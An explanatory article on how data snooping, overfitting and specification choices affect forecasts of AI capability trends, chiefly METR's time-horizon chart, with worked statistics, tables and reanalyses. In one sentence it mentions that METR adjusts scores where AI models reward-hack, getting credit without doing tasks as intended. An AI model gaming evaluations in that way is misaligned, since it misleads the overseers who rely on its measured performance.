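# Data snooping and overfitting in forecasts that extrapolate AI capability trends

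## What a capability trend line is and how a search for a good fit misleads

A common way to forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is to extend a trend. An analyst collects past measurements of what AI systems can do, or of the computing power used to build them, fits a line or curve to the points, and reads off its value for a later year. The analyst is free to choose which measure to use, which AI models (released systems such as GPT-5) to include, where to start, and what shape of curve to draw, and usually makes these choices after seeing the data.

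Searching for a good fit can lead to two errors, and a trend line can have both and still look excellent on the chart. *Overfitting* means matching accidental features of past data, which makes the fit look good but the forecast poor. *Data snooping* means using the same data to choose a specification and to judge how good it is. A *specification* is one complete set of analysis choices: measure, data, start date, curve and fitting method.

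### How a point gets onto the chart

Forecasters mostly extrapolate benchmark scores, time horizons and training compute. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the point on the chart is the percentage that an AI model gets right, plotted at its release date. Percentages run out, though. An old benchmark ends near 100% and a new one begins near zero, so no single benchmark covers many years. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, gets around this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that merges many benchmarks into one score per AI model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They assume that

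score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of AI model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An AI model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues find the values of C, D and α that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. Only differences on the resulting scale are meaningful, so the zero point is arbitrary, and they set it at the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande. On this scale, GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5, on its high setting, has 2.65. The public index uses a rescaled version of these numbers.

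A *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The measure comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, where Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, first applied it to 170 software and research tasks. Skilled professionals did most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the length of the task. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. The last step is a logistic fit, separate for each AI model:

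p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

The task length t is known, and the fit gives h and β. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. For OpenAI's o1, h was about 39 minutes. The time horizon does not measure how long the AI model itself works, which is usually much less.

The logistic formula is one way of estimating this quantity. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define it more generally as the task length at which an AI model's success curve crosses the chosen probability, and they get somewhat different horizons from the same runs with a more flexible curve. So each point is an estimate, and the newest points, which matter most to a forecaster, are the least certain. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95%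 range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. On the page with the current chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers seldom publish it, so the value plotted is usually an outsider's estimate. One method multiplies the model's number of adjustable parameters by the number of word fragments it learned from, and then by six, the approximate number of operations per parameter per fragment. Another multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the length of the training run and a guess at how busy the chips were. The resulting trends differ a lot by period and sample. Kwa and colleagues cite a doubling every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, from work by Amodei and Hernandez, and, in discussing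 the years since GPT-2, a doubling every 6 to 10 months. Compute grows 10,000-fold in under four years at the first rate and in about eleven years at ten months per doubling.

### From points to a doubling time

Analysts often keep only the *frontier series*, the sequence of AI models that each beat every earlier one on the measure. The usual fit is then a straight line through the logarithms:

log(quantity) = a + b × date

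A quantity that grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year, becomes a straight line with slope b on this scale. Its *doubling time*, the time it takes to double, is log 2 divided by b. If b is 1.16 per year in natural logarithms, the doubling time is 0.693/1.16, or 0.60 years (218 days), and the quantity multiplies by 3.2 each year. The ECI needs no logarithm because its scale already has the logistic function built in. Ho and colleagues fit a straight line directly to the capability scores and find that the frontier rises 0.55 units a year.

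The 218 days come from an example by Kwa and colleagues that also shows how much the forecast date depends on b. Going from o1's 39 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes a factor of about 257, or eight doublings, so the line reaches a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be 0.6 years later. If instead the true doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later.

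### Trying many fits

A polynomial with twelve coefficients can fit any twelve points with different dates exactly, but extending it into the future gives worthless forecasts. This is an extreme case of overfitting. Kwa and colleagues had only 12 frontier AI models, and they kept to a line with two parameters because they thought a curve with more parameters would be more likely to overfit than to predict well.

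A straight line can also overfit if the analyst tries different sets of data points and keeps the one that gives the preferred result. In early exploratory work, the same researchers saw a doubling time of about six months in AI models from 2023 onward, and about three months in models from 2024 alone. They concluded that no extrapolation from so little data would be robust, and collected more. An analyst who wanted a fast trend could have published the three-month figure. The line would have had only two parameters and might have fit well, and readers could not have seen from the chart that the analyst had also tried a different start date.

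Statisticians call the general problem *multiple comparisons*. The chance of a false alarm rises as an analyst tries more tests or fits. Suppose there is nothing to find, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The probability that twenty independent tests all avoid one is 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. For ten tests it is 40%. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (Koshiyama and Firoozye, 2019) gives the same figure for ten tests in its review of the problem in finance.

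The 64% holds only for independent tests, and fits to one AI series are far from independent. Trends that start in January 2023 and March 2023 share almost all their points, so an accident that distorts one will usually distort the other. Twenty identical tests have a 5% chance of producing at least one false alarm, the same as a single test. If the twenty tests fall into four independent groups of five identical ones, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. The average number of false alarms per twenty tests is one in every case, but related tests tend to give false alarms together, so more sets of twenty have none and the rest tend to have several. The overlap also means that when twenty closely related fits agree, they provide little more evidence than one of them would.

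### What finance learned, and what carries over

Finance ran into this problem early because it has many trading rules and only one price history to test them on. Someone developing a rule tests it on historical prices, sees where it lost money, adjusts it and tests it again. Each adjustment is another attempt, even if nobody counts it, and after enough attempts some rule will show a profit by luck. Koshiyama and Firoozye credit Lo and MacKinlay (1990) with the first attempt to measure the effect, in studies of what earns investors a higher return. White later devised a test that compares the best rule with what luck alone would produce across all the rules tested, and Sullivan, Timmermann and White applied it in 1999 to technical trading rules, which use past market data such as prices.

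Many AI forecasters also search the same history, and theirs is far shorter. Daily share prices supply thousands of observations, whereas METR (2026) covered 14 AI models, 11 of them at the frontier, when it re-estimated its time horizons on a larger set of 228 tasks. METR publishes its data, and Nguyen and Fithian list a string of critiques and reanalyses on blogs and forums, but nobody has counted all the attempts to fit a trend. Koshiyama and Firoozye leave open whether, in finance, one analyst's result should count for less because other analysts have searched the same data. There is a good case that it should in AI forecasting, since a person who fits a line to time horizons today has almost certainly seen METR's chart and chooses a specification with that chart in mind.

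The null hypothesis, the uninteresting possibility that a test tries to rule out, carries over less well from finance to AI. In finance, it is that a trading rule earns no more than some benchmark return, which is often true. In AI, it would be that capabilities are not rising, which nobody believes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the rise, and they point out that release dates are not used to estimate time horizons, so the estimation method cannot have produced the rise. Ho and colleagues likewise use no dates when they estimate capability.

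A search can distort the estimated steepness of the line or the verdict on whether it has bent. If twenty independent specifications all estimate the same true slope, each with a normally distributed random error, the steepest estimate will be too steep by about 1.9 standard errors on average. If the standard error is a tenth of the slope, an analyst who publishes the steepest line will on average report growth nearly a fifth too fast, even though none of the twenty specifications is biased. The exaggeration is smaller when the fits are related, for the same reason that the 64% is smaller.

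### Why a high R² is weak evidence

Trend charts often include an R², the share of the variation in the data that the fitted line accounts for. Kwa and colleagues report an R² of at least 0.96 for their exponential fit, depending on the exact data and method. Such a high value is less impressive than it looks, because R² measures variation around the average of the whole series. In a series that climbs steadily, nearly all of that variation comes from the climb itself, so almost any rising line will account for most of it.

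If the points are spread evenly over ten doublings of task length, roughly from a 3.5-second task to a one-hour task, an R² of 0.96 means that a typical AI model lies about a factor of 1.5 above or below the line. With the same scatter over only three doublings, R² drops to about 0.68. The line fits no worse, and R² is lower only because the data cover a shorter range.

R² can help rule out a curve that fits badly, as it did when Kwa and colleagues rejected a straight line on the unlogged scale. It is much less useful for judging the slope or choosing among curves that all rise. When METR switched to its new tasks but kept the old estimates for the three earliest AI models, R² fell slightly and the doubling time stayed at 196 days. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* presents four reasonable curves that fit the past about equally well but give very different forecasts.

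The same caution applies when an analyst checks one AI measure against another. Ho and colleagues find an R² of 0.85 between their capability score and the logarithm of the time horizon. Both rise with release date, so they would correlate to some extent whatever they measured. Ho and colleagues also tried individual benchmarks as predictors of time horizon. Eighteen had enough AI models in common with METR's data, and the median R² was 0.62, but FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97 on about ten points. They give that figure little weight because high correlations are more likely with so few points. An analyst who tried all eighteen benchmarks and published only the best result would make the relationship look much stronger than it typically was.

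### Tests on unseen data, and two kinds of interval

An *out-of-sample test* compares a forecast with data that played no part in choosing or fitting it. A *backtest* is an out-of-sample test run on the past, by fitting to early data and predicting later data. (In finance, the word often covers any trial on historical prices, including those used to tune the trading rule, hence "backtest overfitting".) The standard is hard to meet because later data can influence the choice of curve even when it is left out of the fit. For example, an analyst might fit an exponential to data up to 2023 and find that it predicts 2025 well. If the analyst picked an exponential because the whole chart looks like one, the later points influenced the forecast, and the test is not truly out-of-sample.

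Kwa and colleagues ran something like a backtest in reverse, checking the trend among AI models from 2023 on against earlier models. They wrote a new set of very short tasks to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The task writers followed good practice by not looking at AI results while they worked. The recent trend had a doubling time of 191 days, close to the 212 days for the full series. In a revision that added OpenAI's o3, the figures became 172 and 207 days, which are further apart but still within the margin of error. The comparison somewhat overstates the agreement, because the full series includes the recent models.

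Analysts express uncertainty with two kinds of range. The first, a *confidence interval*, is a range for a feature of the trend, such as its slope. The 95% confidence interval for the 212-day doubling time was 171 to 249 days. Kwa and colleagues computed it by repeating the analysis on 10,000 random resamples of task families, tasks and attempts, so it reflects chance in which tasks and attempts were sampled. It doesn't reflect uncertainty about the list of AI models, the start date or the exponential curve, because these were the same in every resample.

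A *prediction interval* is a range meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability, here the time horizon of some AI model that does not exist yet. It is wider, because the new AI model will miss the line even if the line is right. For a straight-line fit the distances to either side of the forecast are

confidence: k × s × √(1/n + d²/S)

prediction: k × s × √(1 + 1/n + d²/S)

where s is the typical distance of the points from the line, n is their number, d is the time from the average date in the data to the forecast date, S is the sum of the squared distances of the dates from that average, and k is about 2.2 for twelve points at the 95% level. Take twelve AI models at even intervals over six years, with a scatter of 0.6 doublings, and forecast three years past the last one. The confidence interval reaches a factor of 2.4 to either side of the line, the prediction interval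 a factor of 3.6. Both formulas treat the measure, the start date and the curve as settled in advance, so neither range gets any wider if the analyst tried nineteen other specifications first.

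## Listing the choices behind a trend and measuring their effect

An audit of a trend line begins with a list of every choice that could reasonably have gone another way. The analyst then refits the line under the alternatives and sees how far the result moves. For METR's chart of time horizons, as it stood in the spring of 2026, the list looks like this:

| Choice | What METR does | Reasonable alternatives |
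|---|---|---|
| Measure | Time horizon on software tasks | Time horizon in another field; the ECI; a single benchmark |
| Tasks | All 228 | Only the unpublished ones; only those longer than a minute |
| Length of a task | Geometric mean of successful human times, or an expert's estimate | An average that allows for failed attempts; a cap on the longest times |
| Success threshold | 50% | 80%; whatever rate humans reach on the same tasks |
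| Success curve | Logistic, with a separate steepness for each AI model | One steepness for all AI models; a more flexible curve |
| Weighting | A task in a family of n similar tasks counts 1/√n | Every task counts equally |
| AI models | The frontier series | Every AI model measured |
| Start date | 2019 | 2023; 2024 |
| Trend curve | Exponential | Superexponential; S-shaped |

The *success curve* gives one AI model's chance of success at each task length. The *trend curve* runs through the time horizons of many AI models, plotted by release date. Growth is *superexponential* when its doubling time keeps shrinking.

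Some choices affect the data points before anyone fits a trend line. METR's staff check runs for reward hacking, in which an AI model gets credit without doing the task as intended, and change the scores where they find it. METR also lacks the capacity to measure every release, and its time horizons page, last updated in May 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as missing. When METR moved to its second task suite, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because it thought that models far from the frontier were unlikely to change the trend. This was a sensible way to save work, but outsiders can't fully test how including every model would affect the trend.

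An analyst who compares several benchmarks needs a rule for which ones to include, preferably one that ignores their trends. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for more than half of the AI models, doubling the length of a task multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. On such a benchmark, the time a task takes people predicts AI success too weakly for a time horizon to mean much. An analyst could not use this rule to drop a benchmark because its time horizon grew too slowly. But the rule narrows the conclusion, because similar trends in the remaining fields are evidence only about fields where tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI.

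The number of specifications grows quickly. Two task suites, three start dates, two success thresholds, two rules for including AI models and four trend curves give

2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 96 specifications

Adding one more choice with two options, such as the weighting, doubles the 96 combinations to 192. METR has no estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the second suite, so a series on that suite can't start in 2019 without reusing the old estimates. If those aren't reused, 16 of the 96 combinations are impossible.

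The analyst also needs an outcome that every specification can produce. The date when the trend reaches a one-month horizon works better than a doubling time, because only an exponential has a constant doubling time. However, an S-shaped curve may never reach that horizon.

### Fitting every combination

In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* (1983), the economist Edward Leamer complained that researchers fitted many regressions and published the ones they liked. Leamer wanted them to report the highest and lowest estimates that any acceptable specification could give, and to call a result fragile if the two were far apart. In Leamer's example, the apparent effect of executions on the murder rate changed sign depending on which other variables the analyst thought important. However, these two estimates come from the most extreme specifications, so a single bad specification can make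 any result look fragile.

In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) keep all the estimates in between. They first list the specifications that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant, then fit them all and plot the estimates from lowest to highest. Each option has a row below the plot, with a mark under every estimate that used it. If all the marks for a 2024 start date sit at one end, the start date has a large effect. A grid with every combination of options also allows exact comparisons. The 96 specifications form 48 pairs that differ only in the success threshold, and the typical difference within a pair measures the effect of that choice.

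*Multiverse analysis* is closely related to specification curve analysis but puts more emphasis on preparing the data. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) points out that different decisions about what to exclude or recode turn the same raw data into different data sets, which can give different results. For time horizons, these decisions include how to treat reward hacking, failed human attempts and missing AI models. The *Specification Curve Analysis* entry in FORRT's glossary of research methods cites a suggestion that the two methods differ in how they display results and in their use of statistical tests.

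The plot shows how wide the range is, which choices produce it, and where the published estimate lies within it. It can't show how likely any result is, because the share of specifications that give a result depends on which choices the analyst listed. Suppose one of the four trend curves always gives a late date and the other three always give an early one. Then 24 of the 96 specifications, or 25%, give a late date. If the analyst adds two slight variants of the late curve, the share rises to 72 of 144, or 50%, without any new evidence about AI.

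Simonsohn and colleagues add a joint test for this reason. The analyst creates data sets in which the effect is absent, runs every specification on each of them, and checks how often chance alone gives estimates as strong as the real ones. To test for a change in the growth rate of AI capabilities, the analyst would have to simulate data with a steady rise. Shuffling the release dates among the AI models would test only whether capabilities are rising at all, which is not in doubt.

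Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) warn that these methods mislead if the listed options are not interchangeable. For example, AI models reach a one-month horizon later at an 80% success threshold than at 50% because 80% is a harder standard. The gap between the two dates does not measure uncertainty about either one, so the specifications for each threshold belong in separate plots.

The two thresholds are not independent evidence either. In METR's logistic fit, the 80% horizon follows from the 50% horizon h and the steepness β:

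80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon when β is 0.87, and a tenth when β is 0.6. METR acknowledged in January 2026 that an AI model can end up with a lower 80% horizon if it improves only on hard tasks, the kind it solves about 20% of the time, because its new successes flatten the whole curve.

### The shape of the success curve

No one seems to have published a full specification curve for an AI trend, but several analysts have varied some of the choices behind METR's horizons. METR did the most thorough work after finding a mistake of its own. Alexander Barry of METR described it in a March 2026 note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*.

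The mistake was a setting that penalized steep success curves. Such penalties, called *regularization*, often help to prevent overfitting, but this one made all the curves slightly too flat. Most of the tasks are much shorter than a strong AI model's horizon, so the model's curve crosses 50% near the edge of the data, and flattening it moves that crossing to longer tasks. Most of the tasks are too long for a weak AI model, so flattening its curve moves the crossing to shorter tasks. The mistake therefore tended to lower the horizons estimated for older models and raise those for newer ones, which made the trend look steeper than it was. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%.

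The effect on the long-run trend was small. GPT-4's horizon is about four minutes. If the correction left that unchanged and lowered the newest model's horizon from 15 hours to 12, the number of doublings between them fell from 7.8 to 7.5, and the doubling time over that period rose by about 4%.

METR then asked whether the logistic curve was a good choice. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, yet AI models occasionally fail them. These failures strongly affect the fit, because a failure where the curve predicted 99.9% success adds three times as much to the loss as one where it predicted 90%. Minimizing the loss therefore flattens the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

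METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon at the time, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Barry edited the model's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the edited results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

Barry also tried eleven other ways to estimate a horizon from the same runs. Some used curves that allow more failures on easy tasks, one gave every AI model's curve the same steepness, and the simplest took a rolling average of success rates. For recent AI models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Dropping the family weighting or the shortest tasks changed the horizons by less than 10%.

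METR compared these fits on held-out data. For each AI model and each family of similar tasks, it refitted the curve without that family and predicted the AI model's results on it. Leaving out one task at a time would have made the test too easy, because near-copies of the missing task would have stayed in the data. The logistic curve with one steepness for all AI models predicted best. Estimating a separate steepness for each apparently added more noise than information, a mild case of overfitting. However, this check doesn't directly test the trend, because it measures how well the curves predict the same AI models' results on other tasks, not how well the trend predicts next year's AI models.

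Nguyen and Fithian took the winner of that comparison as their baseline and relaxed another assumption, that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI model. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. Barry had tried fitting a separate spline for each AI model, without success. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one spline to all 26 AI models at once, so they had far more data for estimating each part of the curve.

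They tested two versions. The simpler one only adds the spline. The fuller one also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and accounts for how often repeated runs agree. All of an AI model's attempts at a task have the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. So eight attempts at one task provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

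Nguyen and Fithian scored the methods on task families left out of the fit, using four scoring rules and three weightings. Both versions scored better than the baseline on all twelve combinations, but the twelve scores come from the same predictions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than twelve independent tests would be. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual AI models the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

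The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI models, so a small gain in ability can move a model from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase, but it takes a much larger gain. AI models of the GPT-4 era fall in the flat stretch, and some of their new estimates lie outside METR's 95% intervals. The early points of a trend line that starts in 2023 therefore depend heavily on the method, although the methods nearly agree for the strongest AI models.

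### How much depends on a few long tasks

METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) mainly objects that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that frontier models' horizons passed through during 2025. With so few tasks, failing a handful can lower a model's estimated horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly 60% of the tasks between one and two hours, but its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it solved none of the six tasks between two and four hours, which were mostly cybersecurity contests.

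Fourteen tasks span two doublings of task length, or seven tasks per doubling, so solving one more adds roughly a seventh of a doubling to a model's horizon. That raises the horizon by about 10%, which is four weeks of progress at a doubling time of 196 days. The topics of the tasks are also public, and many are in areas that developers train for anyway, such as cybersecurity and machine learning. A developer could therefore raise its models' horizon without trying to, and without its models improving as much in other areas.

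In the same critique, shash42 makes the more radical claim that the logistic formula produces an exponential trend almost automatically. As evidence, shash42 recovered a similar trend from each AI model's overall score, without using the results on individual tasks. In the comments, a METR employee replaced the logistic curve with a straight line and still found an exponential trend, though many of the fits were poor. The employee said the trend is exponential because METR's task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and overall scores rise at a roughly constant rate.

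The arithmetic supports this reply. Task length doubles 15.8 times between one second and 16 hours. If tasks are spread evenly over those doublings and an AI model solves everything up to its horizon and nothing beyond, each extra percentage point in its overall score adds 0.158 doublings to its horizon. Another commenter put the overall scores at 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. The nine-point gap between o3 and Opus 4.5 therefore comes to 1.4 doublings, or a factor of 2.7, which is close to the factor of about three between METR's fitted horizons for the two models.

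A reader who estimated each horizon only from tasks of nearby length found a similar trend, with somewhat wider intervals, so the logistic curve isn't responsible for the trend. The trend isn't automatic either, because the line would have gone flat if scores had stalled for a year. But the exponential depends on measuring tasks by the logarithm of human time, and a chart of the raw scores would show a slow, steady climb.

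METR's staff did not contest the complaint about the number of tasks. One of the original paper's authors put the limited number and distribution of tasks near the top of a list of reasons why people overrate time horizons. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the newer chart shows a trend over several years, but that its intervals are too wide to separate plainly different AI models over shorter periods. For example, the intervals for GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) overlap substantially.

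The second suite has more long tasks, but frontier models soon came close to saturating it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the interval's width to this near-saturation and the shortage of very long tasks. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval is an extrapolation.

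METR's March note shows that a few tasks can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out usually changes a 50% time horizon by no more than 5 to 10%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it cuts the horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from removing five long machine-learning tasks from RE-Bench, including one on which Opus 4.6 always succeeded and Claude Opus 4.5 never had.

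Training on the public tasks would explain this pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorization in simple checks. Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on other tasks that involve optimizing something, as most of the RE-Bench tasks do. METR's explanation, that a few tasks happened to suit the model, is plausible. Whichever explanation is right, the horizon estimate is fragile, because leaving out the public tasks would have been a reasonable choice from the start.

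### Uncertain human times

Task length, the horizontal axis of a success curve, is also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts lie within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. Averaging four attempts reduces the factor to about 1.65. But 29% of the tasks have no usable human time, only an expert's estimate, and 80% of such estimates lie within a factor of 4.

Some tasks rank among the longest because their listed times are too high, so these errors do not simply cancel out. The longest tasks are on average shorter than listed, and an AI model that solves them gets too much credit. Capping all task lengths at 8 hours lowers the 50% horizons of recent AI models by 10 to 15%.

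METR also tried to estimate what the horizon would be without noise in the task lengths. It added artificial noise, with 200 simulated data sets at each noise level, measured how the horizon changed, and extended that relationship back to zero noise. The resulting estimate for Opus 4.6 is 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the published figure. This estimate extrapolates beyond the data, and METR can't rule out a true reduction anywhere between zero and 60%.

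METR combined this correction with four success curves and two sets of tasks. With the uncorrected horizons, that makes a small multiverse of sixteen specifications for one AI model. The table gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in hours. Some uncorrected values are approximate because they come from dividing out METR's percentage changes.

| Success curve | All tasks | All tasks, noise-corrected | Private tasks | Private tasks, noise-corrected |
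|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate steepness | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Same, with success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Logistic, one steepness for all | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Weibull (a curve from survival analysis) | 11.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

The published 12 hours is the highest of the sixteen, and the median is about 7.1 hours. The table also shows that the choice of curve matters less after the noise correction, which changing one choice at a time would miss. On the full task set, the four curves range from 8.4 to 12.0 hours before the correction and from 6.8 to 7.9 hours after it. The curves disagreed mostly because some are more sensitive to errors in the human times.

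Other reasonable choices raise the horizon, so the published figure may not be too high. METR's human times come from successful attempts, and people who failed would presumably have needed longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widens the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people, which could arise if the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

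### Errors in level and errors in slope

The doubling time can hold steady while the horizons move so much because an error that changes every horizon by the same proportion doesn't change the slope of the trend on a logarithmic chart. If all human times are 50% too long, every horizon is 50% too high, and the whole line shifts up. A forecast date then moves by log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 doublings, which is about four months at a doubling time of 196 days.

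An error that grows with task length tilts the line. A simple formula covers both cases:

log(measured horizon) = c + (1 + g) × log(true horizon)

The constant c shifts the level of the trend, while g changes its slope, so the measured doubling time is the true one divided by 1 + g. A forecaster can often tolerate a large c, but the error from a small g grows with every further doubling.

Much of the known disagreement is about the level of time horizons rather than how fast they grow. METR finds very similar trends at the 50% and 80% thresholds. In other fields, it finds different horizons but similar exponential trends. Jonas Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too high, but that correcting them shifts forecast dates by no more than about a year. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that no AI model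 scored above 30% on the messier half of METR's original tasks, which more closely resemble ordinary work. That is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as a measure of usefulness on the job, but Kwa and colleagues found that performance on the messier tasks was improving at a similar rate.

Changing the definition of success can greatly alter a trend's slope. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% threshold with the task length at which an AI model's success curve meets the human one. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Much of the difference arises because human success also falls as tasks get longer, so the two curves meet at a shallow angle and a small rise in one moves the crossing a long way. If the curves' steepness, β, is 0.9 for AI models and 0.65 for humans, each doubling of the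 50% horizon moves the crossing by 0.9/(0.9 − 0.65), or 3.6 doublings, which is about the ratio of 6.8 to 1.9.

The faster trend may be right, and its comparison with people is closer to what many forecasters want to know. But it depends strongly on the human success curve and would greatly magnify any errors in that curve. It also measures a different quantity from the 50% trend, so the two do not belong in one specification curve as estimates of the same thing.

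Bias in the human completion times could also change the trend's slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the times for long tasks too short relative to those for easy tasks. True growth would then be faster than the chart shows. This can't be tested with the public data, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check it.

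Expert estimates create a similar risk, and METR now relies on them more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest measurements, on a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Independent errors in many estimates would largely average out, but a shared tendency to overestimate the times for long tasks would not. If the estimates were correct at one hour but double the true time at 40 hours, with the bias growing steadily in between, an apparent rise from 1 hour to 40 (5.3 doublings) would really be a rise to 20 hours (4.3 doublings). The true doubling time would then be 4.4 months.

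The problems in METR's March note fall between these cases, because they mainly affect the newest points. The noise in human times made little difference to 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5, and the public tasks made a large difference only for Opus 4.6. Such an error changes the slope more when the trend covers a shorter period. With twelve AI models spaced evenly over six years and a doubling time of 196 days, cutting the last horizon by 40% raises the doubling time by 3%, to about 202 days. With six AI models over eighteen months and a doubling time of 4 months, the same cut raises it by 13%, to 4.5 months.

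## Testing a start date or a claimed acceleration

The same measure can give very different doubling times depending on where the series starts. When METR introduced its second task suite in January 2026, it fitted an exponential to the frontier series from 2019, from 2023 and from 2024, on the old tasks and on the new ones. These are the doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where METR published them:

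| Start of series | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

At 196 days per doubling, the time horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 a year. At 89 days, it grows by a factor of 17. The start date affects the trend much more than the choice of tasks does. Moving the start from 2019 to 2024 multiplies the number of doublings per year by 1.8 on the old tasks and by 2.2 on the new ones, while changing the tasks multiplies it by at most 1.26. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks, five doublings short of a working month. From there, the trend reaches a working month in 2.7 years if the series starts in 2019, 1.8 years if it starts in 2023 and 1.2 years if it starts in 2024.

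The new tasks steepen the trend since 2023 mainly because they lower its starting point. They add 0.77 doublings to the growth between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Of these, 0.63 come from the drop in GPT-4's estimated horizon from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

The interval for the new tasks from 2023 ends at 161 days, and the one for the full series on the old tasks begins at 162. This does not show that growth sped up, because both intervals, like the one for the original 212-day trend, cover only chance in the sample of tasks and attempts. A test for acceleration also has to account for the scatter of the AI models around the line and for the choice of 2023 as the start date. The fits from 2024 use the fewest AI models and give the most striking result,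 but they have no interval.

A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, took the January figures as confirmation that growth had been faster since 2024, which METR had first suggested from six data points. The confirmation is weak because the new fit includes some of the same AI models. The post also gives a doubling time of about four months for 2024–2025 and about three months for 2025 alone. Those figures match METR's fits starting in 2023 and 2024, respectively, so the post seems to have moved both start dates a year later.

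Splitting a series by calendar year causes similar trouble. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research wrote that horizons had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days so far in 2025. These figures look like a steady acceleration, but Greenblatt noted that the data also fit a one-time bump when OpenAI released o3, followed by growth closer to the historical rate. Greenblatt forecast about 170 days per doubling for the next two years.

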